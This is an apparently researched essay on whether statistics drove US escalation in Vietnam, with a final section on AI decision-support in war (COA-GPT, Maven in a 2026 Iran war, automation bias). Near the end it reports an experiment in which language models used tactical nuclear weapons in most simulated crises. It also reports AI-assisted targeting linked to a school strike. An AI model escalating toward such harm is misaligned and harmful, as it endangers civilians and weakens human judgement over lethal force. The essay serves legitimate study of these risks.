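Officials who distrusted the numbers had trouble making their case in a form that others would accept. Time's essay *Briefings* observes that the need to be brief made officials rely on hard facts and statistics even when a subject "defied quantification". McNamara could show sorties or enemy dead on a chart in a minute, but FitzGerald had only a sense that the war would be harder than it looked, and Ball could not measure how hostile the countryside would be to American soldiers. McNamara had likewise objected that the SIGMA war games gave too much weight to emotion.

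Officials who favoured escalation could support the existing goal with a guess, while those who questioned it needed data. McGeorge Bundy had recommended bombing even though he put its odds of success at 25 to 75 percent, and the Joint Staff group of July 1965 gave no odds at all.

Data did help dissenters inside the Pentagon. Enthoven's memoranda against the 1967 troop request gave McNamara arguments he could use with the generals, and McNamara asked the CIA for independent estimates because he no longer trusted those from Saigon. But a superior who had already decided what the answer should be could still reject good figures. Sam Adams used captured documents to support a higher count of enemy forces, and the CIA agreed to publish a lower one. When Sarris drew on the military's own statistics, McNamara disputed his right to interpret them.

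Humphrey wrote to Johnson about voters, and McNamara brought him two years of studies on bombing and attrition, but neither changed the policy. Johnson may not have needed persuading that the war was going badly. Hughes cites recorded conversations from 1964 in which Johnson agreed with his old mentor, Senator Richard Russell of Georgia, that the United States faced a quagmire. Helms recalled in his memoirs that Johnson told him he secretly agreed with those who wanted to declare victory and leave, but could not do it "without being torn apart by the Kennedys". Helms was writing decades later, but the remark is consistent with the recordings. If Johnson thought that losing Vietnam would destroy his presidency, better statistics on the war would not have answered his main objection to ending it.

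### Thomson's account and the groupthink thesis

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who had worked at the State Department and the White House, left the government in 1966. In "How Could Vietnam Happen?", published in the Atlantic in April 1968, he described what he called the domestication of dissenters. Once Ball began to express doubts, Thomson wrote, his colleagues encouraged him to become the official devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to speak from time to time, which left him feeling he had done his duty and his colleagues feeling they had listened. Johnson similarly used to greet Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

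Thomson also described the "effectiveness trap", in which an official keeps quiet for fear of losing influence he hopes to use later, on an issue where he has a better chance. The same reasoning applies the next time. Humphrey's treatment gave officials good reason to think this way. Thomson was explaining his own behaviour and that of his colleagues, so his account is stronger on how dissent felt from inside than on what Johnson thought.

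The Yale psychologist Irving Janis drew on Thomson in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972). By groupthink he meant that members of a close-knit group want agreement so much that they stop weighing alternatives realistically. They suppress their own doubts, put pressure on anyone who disagrees and shield the leader from unwelcome information. Janis thought this described Johnson and the small circle who discussed the war with him over lunch on Tuesdays.

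Later scholars, who could read far more of the record, disputed this. Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon Papers project, and Richard Betts argued in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979) that presidents received realistic and often pessimistic advice and escalated anyway because they thought losing would be worse. The political scientist Larry Berman concluded in *Planning a Tragedy* (1982) that Johnson had largely made up his mind before the July 1965 debates and used them to show that he had heard every side. David Barrett found in *Uncertain Warriors* (1993) that Johnson sought advice widely, including from opponents of the war. The historian Fredrik Logevall argued in *Choosing War* (1999) that Johnson and his advisers knew the prospects were poor and chose to fight partly to protect their own credibility.

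Janis's critics have the better case about Johnson. He heard Ball out in person, asked McNamara directly whether victory was possible and shared his own fears with Russell, so his advisers do not seem to have shielded him from doubt. Janis is more convincing about the people around Johnson. McNamara, Rusk and Bundy kept Ball's first memorandum to themselves, and Helms sealed his paper in an envelope. But fear of leaks and of Johnson's temper explains their caution at least as well as a wish for harmony does.

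Janis recommended that leaders appoint a devil's advocate at important meetings to argue as forcefully as a good lawyer would. Johnson had let Ball, who was a lawyer, argue against the war since 1965.

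## Whether the numbers drove the escalation

Johnson escalated the war after hearing the case against it, and historians still disagree about how much statistics influenced his choice. Some think officials trusted misleading numbers, while others think they had too little analysis. Still others think officials understood the odds and escalated for political reasons. Officials may also have used figures mainly to defend what they had already decided.

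### The McNamara fallacy

Halberstam did the most to popularise the idea that McNamara's faith in numbers misled him. *The Best and the Brightest* describes a 1965 visit to Danang, where a Marine colonel began explaining the terrain and the enemy's position. McNamara interrupted and restated the briefing in statistics. The colonel took the hint and gave the rest in numbers and percentages, so blatantly that a *New York Times* reporter had to leave the tent laughing. McNamara later praised the colonel as one of the finest officers he had met. In *The Perfect War* (1986), the sociologist James William Gibson extended the charge to the whole war effort, arguing that Americans ran the war like a factory, with officers as managers and enemy dead as the product.

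The phrase "McNamara fallacy" comes from a talk about marketing. Daniel Yankelovich, a social scientist and pollster, used it in October 1971 in a speech to sales executives in New York. He described four steps:

1. Measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine as far as it went.
2. Ignore what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. He called this "artificial and misleading".
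3. Assume that what is hard to measure is unimportant, which he called "blindness".
4. Conclude that it does not exist, which he called "suicide".

Later writers sometimes credit the steps to another work by Yankelovich. Secret Agency's *Measurement Madness* (2017), for example, cites *Corporate Priorities* and dates the words to 1972.

In an often-repeated story from early 1962, Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general who specialised in counterinsurgency, told McNamara that his list of measures lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of ordinary Vietnamese. McNamara pencilled it in, then erased it because he could not measure it. Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017) quotes a similar complaint from Richard Goodwin, a speechwriter for Kennedy and Johnson. He wrote that officials made no serious effort to explore Hanoi's intentions or the peasants' loyalties,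 because they could not reduce them to charts.

The second step describes Washington well. McGeorge Bundy's odds of 25 to 75 percent were arbitrary, and so were the percentages McNaughton assigned to American aims. The third step fits less well. Intelligence officers wrote about Hanoi's will in November 1964, and in 1966 McNamara asked the CIA for a study of it. Officials escalated even though they knew that Hanoi's will mattered and that they could not measure it.

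The fallacy better describes the war in the field. Pimentel (2025), an essayist who blames McNamara's metrics for the defeat, cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. The law explains why commanders inflated body counts, but it doesn't show whether Johnson sent troops because of them.

### The computer that answered "You won in 1964!"

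The most famous story about numbers in Vietnam is a joke that, according to Summers (1983) in *Vietnam Lessons*, "made the rounds" of the Army as the war was ending. When the Nixon administration took over in 1969, Pentagon officials fed a computer all their data on North Vietnam and the United States, including population, gross national product and the size of the armed forces. They asked when the United States would win, and the answer came back, "You won in 1964!" Summers, an Army colonel and Vietnam veteran who taught at the Army War College, had also used the story in his book *On Strategy* (1982).

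The details of the story vary between tellings. In Ken Burns and Lynn Novick's 2017 television documentary, the military historian James Willbanks set it in 1967 and said the machine ran all weekend and produced a card reading "You won in 1965". Willbanks called the story apocryphal, and Summers did not claim to have seen the computer or known anyone who had.

Nextgov looked for a real event behind the joke and found a *Wall Street Journal* report of 27 October 1967. The *Journal* reported that strategists wanted a "victory index", a single statistic combining infiltration, casualties, recruitment, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. It said senior intelligence officials had failed to devise one and were under orders to keep trying. Nextgov suggests that a trial run might have shown that the index had already peaked, but offers no evidence that this happened. Building the index would have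 required weighting each component, and MACV had never settled which of its measures mattered most.

The joke gets the history nearly backwards. In 1967, Enthoven's staff estimated that the war would take more than ten years at best. The optimistic forecasts that year came from Westmoreland and Rostow. The joke is right, though, that a list of tanks and factories leaves out the enemy's willingness to fight.

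Summers blamed Johnson for not mobilising the country, civilian theorists for treating war as bargaining, and the Joint Chiefs for going along. He did not put most of the blame on computers. He wrote that the officials who nearly tripled the sorties over the North in 1966 had "few illusions" about turning the tide and wanted to show commitment, which, if true, means the numbers had not misled them.

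### Too little analysis

Enthoven and his former deputy K. Wayne Smith argued in *How Much Is Enough?* that the Pentagon had analysed the war too little. Time quotes their conclusion that "no one insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war." The Joint Chiefs dismissed the informal studies Enthoven's staff offered. Enthoven later told American Heritage that Westmoreland did not think he needed a scientific assessment of which operations worked, and compared him to surgeons who avoid carefully evaluating surgery for fear of learning that it is ineffective.

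The best evidence for this view is that a few analysts cast doubt on both attrition and the body count using existing battle accounts and captured documents, and they could have asked these questions earlier.

Enthoven and Smith were defending their own profession, though. Time's reviewer noted that their studies came after the crucial policy was under way, and complained that they never explained why McNamara had not applied his own methods to the war. *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*, a chapter of the McNamara study *"I Made Mistakes"*, suggests an answer. McNamara believed that strategy belonged to the White House and the State Department. He saw his own job as only to "comment on the military implications", and on that view his analysts had no reason to ask whether the war was worth fighting.

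More analysis of the same kind might not have helped. Albert Wohlstetter, a leading RAND strategist, argued in *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968) that officials had asked the wrong questions when they debated how many men to send and how much to spend. The basic question, he wrote, was "what for?" He thought a good systems analyst should question the objective as well as the means. The Americans could have concentrated on helping Saigon protect its people, but they chose to destroy enemy units. Whenever the generals asked for more men, the government gave them fewer than they wanted and did not change the objective. Wohlstetter called the result a "mini-brute force policy". Enthoven questioned the strategy in his memorandum of May 1967, but by then American battalions had been fighting for two years.

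McNamara's memoir, *In Retrospect*, partly supports Enthoven and Smith. He wrote that in 1961 the Kennedy administration had failed to ask basic questions, such as whether the loss of South Vietnam would bring down the rest of Southeast Asia and whether American troops could win there. He still defended quantification. In a passage that The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* reprints, he called it "a language to add precision to reasoning about the world", but conceded that it could not deal with morality, beauty or love.

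His explanation works better for 1961 than for 1965, when he already had the CIA's doubts about the domino theory and Ball's memorandum.

### Leaders who knew the odds

If officials had the warnings, they must have had other reasons to escalate. Gelb and Betts (1979), in *The Irony of Vietnam*, argued that the decision-making system worked as intended but produced a failed policy. Presidents would not accept losing South Vietnam, but they did not think preventing that loss was worth invading the North or fighting China, so they took the middle course each time. In the foreword to the 2016 edition, the journalist Fareed Zakaria recalls Henry Kissinger's remark that most memoranda to a president list nuclear war, total capitulation and, as option C, the author's sensible policy. Zakaria calls Vietnam policy "a series of option Cs for fifteen years".

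Johnson escalated in 1965 despite pessimistic forecasts. That spring he said, "I don't see any way of winning," but thought nothing would be as bad as losing. On 22 July the commandant of the Marine Corps, General Wallace Greene, told him the war would take five years and 500,000 troops. Six days later Johnson announced that he was raising the American force in Vietnam to 125,000.

Officials were pessimistic about a military victory but still hoped for a settlement. According to *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*, McNamara expected the bombing to lead to negotiations and the war to be short. Gelb and Betts are right that McNamara did not expect to win by force, but he underestimated what the escalation would lead to.

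Logevall agrees that Johnson and his advisers were pessimistic but thinks they had more freedom to choose. Gelb, in his preface to the 2016 edition, wrote that the policy flowed "almost inevitably" from American democracy and political culture. In *Choosing War*, Logevall argued that Johnson could have found a way out in 1964 or early 1965. He was blunter about officials' sincerity in *America at 250*, where he wrote that those who vowed that the struggle was vital and success near did not necessarily believe it.

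H. R. McMaster, an Army officer who later became Donald Trump's national security adviser, used the same evidence in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) to argue that Johnson and McNamara deceived Congress and the public about the scale of the war, and that the Joint Chiefs, whom he called "five silent men", let them. Greene's estimate fits this account, since Johnson heard it in private and the public did not. Summers had made a similar complaint in 1983. He thought the Chiefs should have threatened to resign in early 1965, and pointed out that Johnson met privately with the Army's chief of staff only twice in the year to June 1966.

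Historian Mark Moyar goes further in the Washington Free Beacon's *In the Mind of McNamara*, claiming that McNamara kept Johnson from following the generals' sound advice. McNamara did filter what reached the president, but Johnson heard from the Chiefs directly in July 1965, and his own fear of China led him to reject an invasion of the North.

### Figures as justification

If Johnson had already decided not to lose, officials may have needed figures mainly to defend the policy. Halberstam came close to this view in his review of McNamara's memoir, where he wrote that systems analysis cannot rescue a bad policy because "humans will simply jiggle the numbers as necessary". The clearest example of this is MACV's ceiling of 300,000 on its estimates of enemy strength.

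Ellsberg, who worked for McNaughton, explained that Pentagon officials wrote memoranda as "drafts" that might leak, to supply talking points even for ideas the drafter thought were terrible. A calculation in such a memorandum might therefore not show why anyone wanted the policy.

The cost estimates probably contributed more to escalation than any body count. McNamara assumed each year that the war would end in June, based ammunition costs on past use while operations were growing, and drew down existing stocks instead of buying new ones. On 1 March 1965, the day before Rolling Thunder began, he told the Joint Chiefs that there was "an unlimited appropriation" for aid to Vietnam. By understating the war's cost, he postponed a debate about inflation while Congress passed a tax cut and Johnson's Great Society programmes.

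Officials also used doubtful figures to argue for restraint. Moyar accuses McNamara of misusing statistics to play down the supplies that Hanoi moved during bombing pauses. The Taubmans accept McNamara's numbers in their 2025 biography of him.

### What the dates show

If misleading numbers caused the escalation, officials must have had them before they escalated. The table compares Johnson's five main decisions with the figures available at the time.

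| Decision | Figures available | Their effect |
|---|---|---|
| February to March 1965: bomb the North | McGeorge Bundy's odds of 25 to 75 percent | Little; no one had yet measured the bombing |
| July 1965: fight a ground war | McNamara's battalion ratios; the Joint Staff group's four-to-one study | The study came 13 days after McNamara drafted his recommendation |
| June 1966: bomb oil storage | The Joint Chiefs' forecast that the North would recover poorly | Helped persuade McNamara, and proved wrong |
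| July 1967: set a ceiling of 525,000 | Enthoven's projections of enemy losses | Supported refusing most of the request |
| March 1968: refuse most of 206,000 | Estimates of costs and enemy losses | Helped to change Clifford's mind |

The measures for which the war is notorious came too late to explain how it began. The hamlet ratings and the monthly Systems Analysis report both began in January 1967, when more than 380,000 Americans were already in South Vietnam. Westmoreland claimed that April that the crossover point had been reached. The oil strikes are the only escalation in the table that clearly depended on a bad forecast.

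The dates are weaker evidence against a narrower version of Halberstam's argument, that favourable counts helped to prolong the war. In 1967 officials told the public that enemy strength was falling and more villagers were secure. They might have found it harder to defend the policy without those figures, though Johnson had other reasons to continue.

Unfavourable figures did not stop the escalation. When the enemy's build-up outpaced the American one in November 1965, McNamara recommended more troops, although the battalion counts also supported Ball's case for getting out. McNamara asked for more men because the goal was to avoid losing, and the numbers affected how many he requested.

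*McNamara at War* shows how little McNamara's own conclusions changed what he did. Taubman and Taubman (2025), in *Excerpt from ‘McNamara at War’*, write that he had stopped believing in a military victory as early as 1965. Moyar, who dislikes the book, also dates McNamara's disenchantment to that year, in November, when North Vietnamese infiltration surged. The book draws on McNaughton's private diary, which *"I Made Mistakes"* had already used. In April 1966 McNamara told McNaughton that he wanted to order the troops home "so bad that I can hardly stand it".

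McNamara never gave Johnson that advice. In Stanford University's *Examining Robert McNamara's double life* (2025), Philip Taubman lists McNamara's reasons for staying. He felt loyal to the president, feared that a Communist victory would spread, and thought his resignation would encourage Hanoi. Logevall (2026), in *The Fog of McNamara*, finds the biography of McNamara mostly convincing, and thinks officials should be more willing to resign over their convictions.

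McNamara did not believe the favorable reports about pacification. *The Fog of McNamara* recounts that he told Harvard professors in a closed meeting in November 1966 that he did not know of "a single square mile of Vietnam that has been pacified". Two months later, the first hamlet ratings counted most of the population as relatively secure. According to a Publishers Weekly review of the biography *McNamara at War*, he kept citing misleading statistics in public to show the war was going well.

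## Vietnam as a precedent for AI advice on war

Officers and scholars now cite Vietnam as a warning about AI decision-support systems, software that uses AI to assess a situation, nominate targets or rank courses of action for decision-makers. Many of them assume that statistics misled American leaders into escalating, a claim historians dispute. In 2026 the United States fought Iran with the help of such a system, and critics of that war have also compared it with Vietnam.

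### The body count and COA-GPT

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025), Italian Army major Vincenzo Gallitelli compared McNamara's body count with the scoring in COA-GPT, an experimental planning program at the US Army Research Laboratory. Staff describe the mission and situation in text and images. A large language model proposes a course of action within seconds, and the commander can ask for changes. The program simulates the plan and reports friendly losses, enemy losses and a total score. The score gains 10 points when the plan eliminates enemy forces or takes key terrain, and loses 10 when friendly units fall or retreat.

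Two invented plans show what this rewards, assuming that each unit counts for 10 points.

| Invented plan | Enemy units destroyed | Key terrain taken | Friendly units lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal attack | 8 | none | 4 | +40 |
| Move around the flank to a bridge | 1 | the bridge | 0 | +20 |

The frontal attack scores twice as high, although it costs four units and leaves the bridge in enemy hands. Gallitelli fears that commanders who rely on enemy losses will repeat the mistake of the body count, which only 2 percent of the American generals in Kinnard's survey considered an effective measure of success. The score also leaves out the enemy's will, civilian attitudes and long-term consequences.

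The comparison is fair about what the two measures leave out, but it works less well for how the body count went wrong, because a simulation records deaths without relying on ambitious officers to report them. COA-GPT also lists friendly losses separately, so a commander would see the four units, and its designers could change the weights in minutes. Gallitelli's objection that the program assumes every unit's location is known seems more serious, because American commanders in Vietnam seldom had that information.

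In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, military ethicist Neil Renic (2026) applies the lesson of Vietnam to the decision to go to war. He argues that American leaders relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics and ignored Vietnamese history and culture. He expects AI to make this worse by treating success as something to calculate, when people first have to decide what would count as success. In Libya in 2011, he writes, an AI system would surely have predicted NATO's quick military victory. That forecast would have been correct but would not have covered the country's disintegration afterwards.

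Libya supports his argument better than Vietnam does, because Johnson had no confident forecast of victory in 1965. Renic's view is closer to Wohlstetter's complaint that officials did not ask what the troops were for.

### People who approve and systems that advise

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, describe two ways AI could help start a war. Automated defences might do so without a human order, for example if unmanned submarines from two navies reacted to each other, or a decision-support system might advise leaders who still make the final decision. Vietnam is a possible precedent only for the second.

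Suppose a president is considering whether to bomb another country. AI systems have picked out the intelligence reports that seem to matter, estimated how the enemy will respond and cut the possible actions down to a ranked list of four. The president chooses one, and officially a human has decided. He can reject the whole list, but he never sees the options the systems dropped, and his staff cannot work out why the systems dropped them. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders in this position will be "merely endorsing computer-generated outputs". They were writing about nuclear weapons, which several governments have promised to keep under human control, and they think the promise is not enough. People tend to accept what a computer recommends, which is called automation bias.

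A human staff can restrict a president's choices in the same way. Every option in William Bundy's final set in November 1964 involved attacking North Vietnam. But Ball could argue with Bundy, and because the drafts survive, historians can see which alternatives the working group dropped and who objected to them.

### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces found and ranked targets with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite, drone, radar and other intelligence. Anthropic's language model Claude ran inside it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, killing Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, and had struck 13,000 targets by the one-month mark. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry,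 2026) cites Pentagon data showing 13,000 targets struck over 38 days. According to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all the American strikes.

Some commentators called this the first AI war, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Israel, Russia and Ukraine had already built AI into their operations. However, *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, describes a rate of precision strikes that the United States had not reached before in its modern history.

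By late November the war remained inconclusive. Khamenei's son led Iran, whose forces were still attacking American bases and the few oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to his party's defeat in the midterm elections.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said the military uses targeting systems to produce as many valuable targets as possible, but the systems do not assess whether hitting more of them will bring success. The defence analyst John Arquilla, in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay published in August, attributes the failure to bombing itself. He writes that the Air Force dropped more tons of bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany, and the United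 States still lost. He argues that generals now hope AI will make strategic bombing decisive, and that the attacks on Iran, Gaza and Lebanon show it will not.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign as head of US Central Command, disagrees. Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer, sets out his case in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, published in November. Cooper said American forces had met their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders. He credited AI with doing in seconds work that had taken hours or days. Another commander said AI had cut the time to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds and made American crews safer.

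Maven was designed to find targets, so the Iran war is better evidence of how AI affects combat than of how it affects the decision to go to war. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their designers intended. If Feldstein is right, the failure was that leaders neither had nor demanded good analysis of whether the strikes would achieve their aims. Enthoven and Smith said much the same about Vietnam.

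### Strikes as a measure of success

The number of targets struck measures effort, as it did in Rolling Thunder. On the first day of strikes on Iran, the attackers hit almost three times as many targets as the Joint Chiefs had recommended in two and a half years of that campaign, although the two counts may be based on different definitions of a target.

In both wars commanders also ran short of targets. In Vietnam, the Chiefs had lowered their standards to lengthen their target list. In July 2026 Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". A system that finds targets faster lets commanders reach the end of the list sooner, but somebody still has to decide what to do next if the enemy has not given way.

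Cooper's defence is reasonable if the objective was only to destroy weapons and bases, because strikes contribute directly to that. But he described the objective as reducing Iran's power beyond its borders, and Iranian forces were still attacking ships and American bases eight months later. They may have been much weaker than before, but the number of strikes cannot show whether they were, just as the number of sorties could not show whether Hanoi was sending fewer men south.

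Arquilla's general verdict on strategic bombing is too sweeping. He concedes that the 1999 air campaign contributed to Serbia's withdrawal from Kosovo, and Clodfelter and Pape thought the 1972 bombing hurt the North Vietnamese army, which depended on fuel and heavy weapons. Arquilla is optimistic about using AI to support troops. He cites a 2019 war game at Fort Benning in which a small defending force that used AI to manage all its reconnaissance soundly defeated a much larger attacker.

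### Time to question a target

Dan Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that earlier weapons carried out human decisions faster, whereas AI produces the verdict itself before anyone can question it. His example of what may be lost is from British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser considers whether they should. The policy adviser's question matters because a lawful strike can still split a coalition or turn a community against the attacker. No fixed rule answers it, so a busy staff can easily neglect it.

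It is uncertain how much time people had for each target in the Iran war. Arquilla divides the day by about 500 targets and gets just under three minutes for each, which assumes that targets were handled one at a time. If twenty teams had worked in parallel, each could have spent nearly an hour on a target. Arquilla does not say how many teams there were.

Renic gives more direct evidence from Gaza, quoting a 2024 investigation of Lavender, an Israeli program that marked people as targets. The investigation reported that personnel often spent only about 20 seconds on each person, just to confirm that the target was male.

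### Bad inputs

On the first day of the war with Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard site. Arquilla writes that Maven's data dated from before the school opened a decade earlier, and that nobody checked recent satellite images. Other press reports also blamed ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes AI's role in the strike as unclear, and the Pentagon had not published its own investigation by late November.

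If these accounts are right, the data were out of date but not deliberately distorted. In Vietnam, the people who supplied the figures often had something to gain from them. Company commanders wanted high body counts, and MACV wanted an enemy total below 300,000. AI does not remove that motive. A system trained on MACV's reports would have reproduced inflated counts as fact, and a reader of its summary would have been further removed from the battlefield than Westmoreland's own staff.

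The people who set up such a system also make choices that change its results. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) call them integrators, because they link the developers with the officials who use the system, and argue that research often neglects them. Officers at Pacific Command similarly lowered the estimate of enemy losses in early 1967 just by revising the rules. Today an integrator might make a comparable change in a setting that ministers don't know about.

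Checking results afterwards would expose some of these errors. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that false assumptions often cause civilian deaths and that AI can speed up such mistakes. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the answer afterwards. Enthoven's analysts did check, by comparing the body count with captured documents, but they did not publish their first results until the war's third year.

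### Cutoffs and ranked lists

The Hamlet Evaluation System is the closest precedent from the Vietnam War for automation bias, because planners bombed hamlets with scores just below a rounding cutoff more often than almost identical hamlets just above it. The planners could not see that a hamlet had narrowly missed a better grade.

A ranked list of targets can hide a near tie in the same way. If a force can strike 500 sites in a day, it will hit the 500th and spare the 501st, even if their scores are almost the same. Officers could see this if the system showed them each score and its uncertainty.

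American rules barely address this kind of influence. Brianna Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. They attribute this gap to the assumption that such software leaves human judgement intact because it does not fire weapons.

### Whether a critic can redo the calculation

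Enthoven's analysts boasted that their calculations on the 1967 troop request were at least reproducible. The same openness allowed the Army staff to find a flaw in the office's later analysis of which side started the fighting.

A critic could check COA-GPT's score in this way, since it is simple addition, but could not trace how the language model arrived at one plan rather than another. Gallitelli warns that commanders may trust such a plan too much or too little because they cannot see the reasoning behind it. An officer can ask the model to explain the plan, but the explanation is also generated text and may not describe how the model produced the plan.

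Officials in Vietnam also used calculations they could not inspect, such as the hamlet grades. Dell and Querubin could reconstruct the calculations decades later only because the records had survived. To do the same for a modern system, a researcher would need the exact version of the model, its instructions and the data it had when it gave its advice.

The Pentagon's current policy makes this harder. Its January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced new models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry object that this leaves too little time to find out how a model fails, and that the old practice of testing a system once does not suit models that change constantly. A presidential memorandum in June made reliability and control one of its four priorities, but gave no office responsibility for them and directed no money to the work.

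Erskine and Miller also raise a concern about accountability. Governments that debate a war leave minutes and memoranda, which the public can use to hold officials responsible after an unjust war. Much of what historians know about how Johnson's advisers reasoned comes from such papers. If an AI system's output replaces debate among officials, they may leave far fewer records of their reasoning.

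### Rival systems

The United States has 18 intelligence organizations, and Erskine and Miller expect several of them to develop their own AI systems. A president in a crisis might then receive conflicting recommendations, or a single one that hides the disagreement. They think this would make it harder for leaders to understand the advice.

Vietnam suggests that open disagreement is the better of those outcomes. The CIA's higher estimate of enemy strength was useful because it contradicted MACV's, and it stopped being useful when the agencies agreed on a number that hid the dispute. A president who hears that two systems disagree at least knows to ask about it.

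Two systems that share data or an underlying model may agree for that reason alone. Most of the statistics in the Defense Intelligence Agency's handbook on the war came from MACV, so it was less independent than it looked. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of companies cleared to supply advanced AI for its most secret networks from one to eight. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did so after a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to place on Claude's use. Having more suppliers makes independent answers possible if the agencies also have separate sources.

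### Deference and selective use

Johnson and McNamara escalated despite pessimistic forecasts, and McNamara still quoted favourable figures in public. The idea of leaders obeying a computer is found mainly in the joke about one that calculated the US had won in 1964. Leaders are at least as likely to quote a machine when it agrees with them and ignore it when it doesn't as to defer to it. AI could make this selective use easier by producing a polished case for whatever they already want.

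Deference was more common among the lower-level planners who used hamlet grades, and the account of Lavender describes people at a similar level. Research on senior officers has only begun. Erskine and Miller credit Paul Lushenko with the first experimental evidence on what makes American officers trust AI in strategic decisions. What officers trust in an experiment may differ from what they accept in a crisis, when their superiors want an answer within the hour.

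### The case for AI advice

Renic argues against relying on AI, but he concedes that human judgement about war has a poor record. Governments have regularly overestimated their chances, and in 2022 both Russian and Western experts expected Ukraine to collapse quickly. AI can process far more information than a human staff can, and it does not seek revenge or worry about contradicting its colleagues. Renic answers that some causes of victory, such as will and luck, are hard to measure. This is a strong objection to a score like COA-GPT's, but a weaker one to language models, which can work from history and interviews without turning them into percentages. FitzGerald could offer McNamara only a feeling about the war, and a language model could at least have compared that feeling with similar reports from other officers.

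AI might have helped most by analyzing captured documents. Troops had been capturing relevant papers for months before Adams used them to question MACV's figure for irregulars, and Enthoven's staff based their estimates of enemy deaths on fewer than 150 documents. Software that could translate and compare thousands of them might have shown in 1966 that both the estimate of enemy strength and the body count were badly wrong. It would not have made MACV lift its ceiling on the strength estimate, since the colonel in charge of that estimate already agreed with the CIA's higher number.

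More calculation would have made less difference in July 1965. Anyone could have worked out by hand how much the Joint Staff group's study of a four-to-one force ratio depended on the number of enemy troops, and McNaughton had asked the group to test its assumptions.

Freedom from emotion could also be dangerous. Arquilla reports an experiment by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had the language models Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 play 21 simulated crises. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76 percent. Arquilla attributes this to AI's lack of moral horror at nuclear war. The design of the games might also have contributed, as critics said of the SIGMA games, and newer models might behave differently. But in Vietnam fear also restrained Johnson, who never invaded the North partly because he feared China.

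Defenders of AI disagree about whether it should give leaders more options or fewer. Gallitelli, who also sees advantages in COA-GPT, notes that a human staff can usually compare two or three plans, while the program can generate dozens. A contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection argues that AI could help commanders by narrowing and ranking their options. A longer list might have helped Johnson in November 1964, but the working group had thought of fallback positions itself, and Admiral Mustin objected even to listing them. He would probably have objected just as much if a computer had suggested them.
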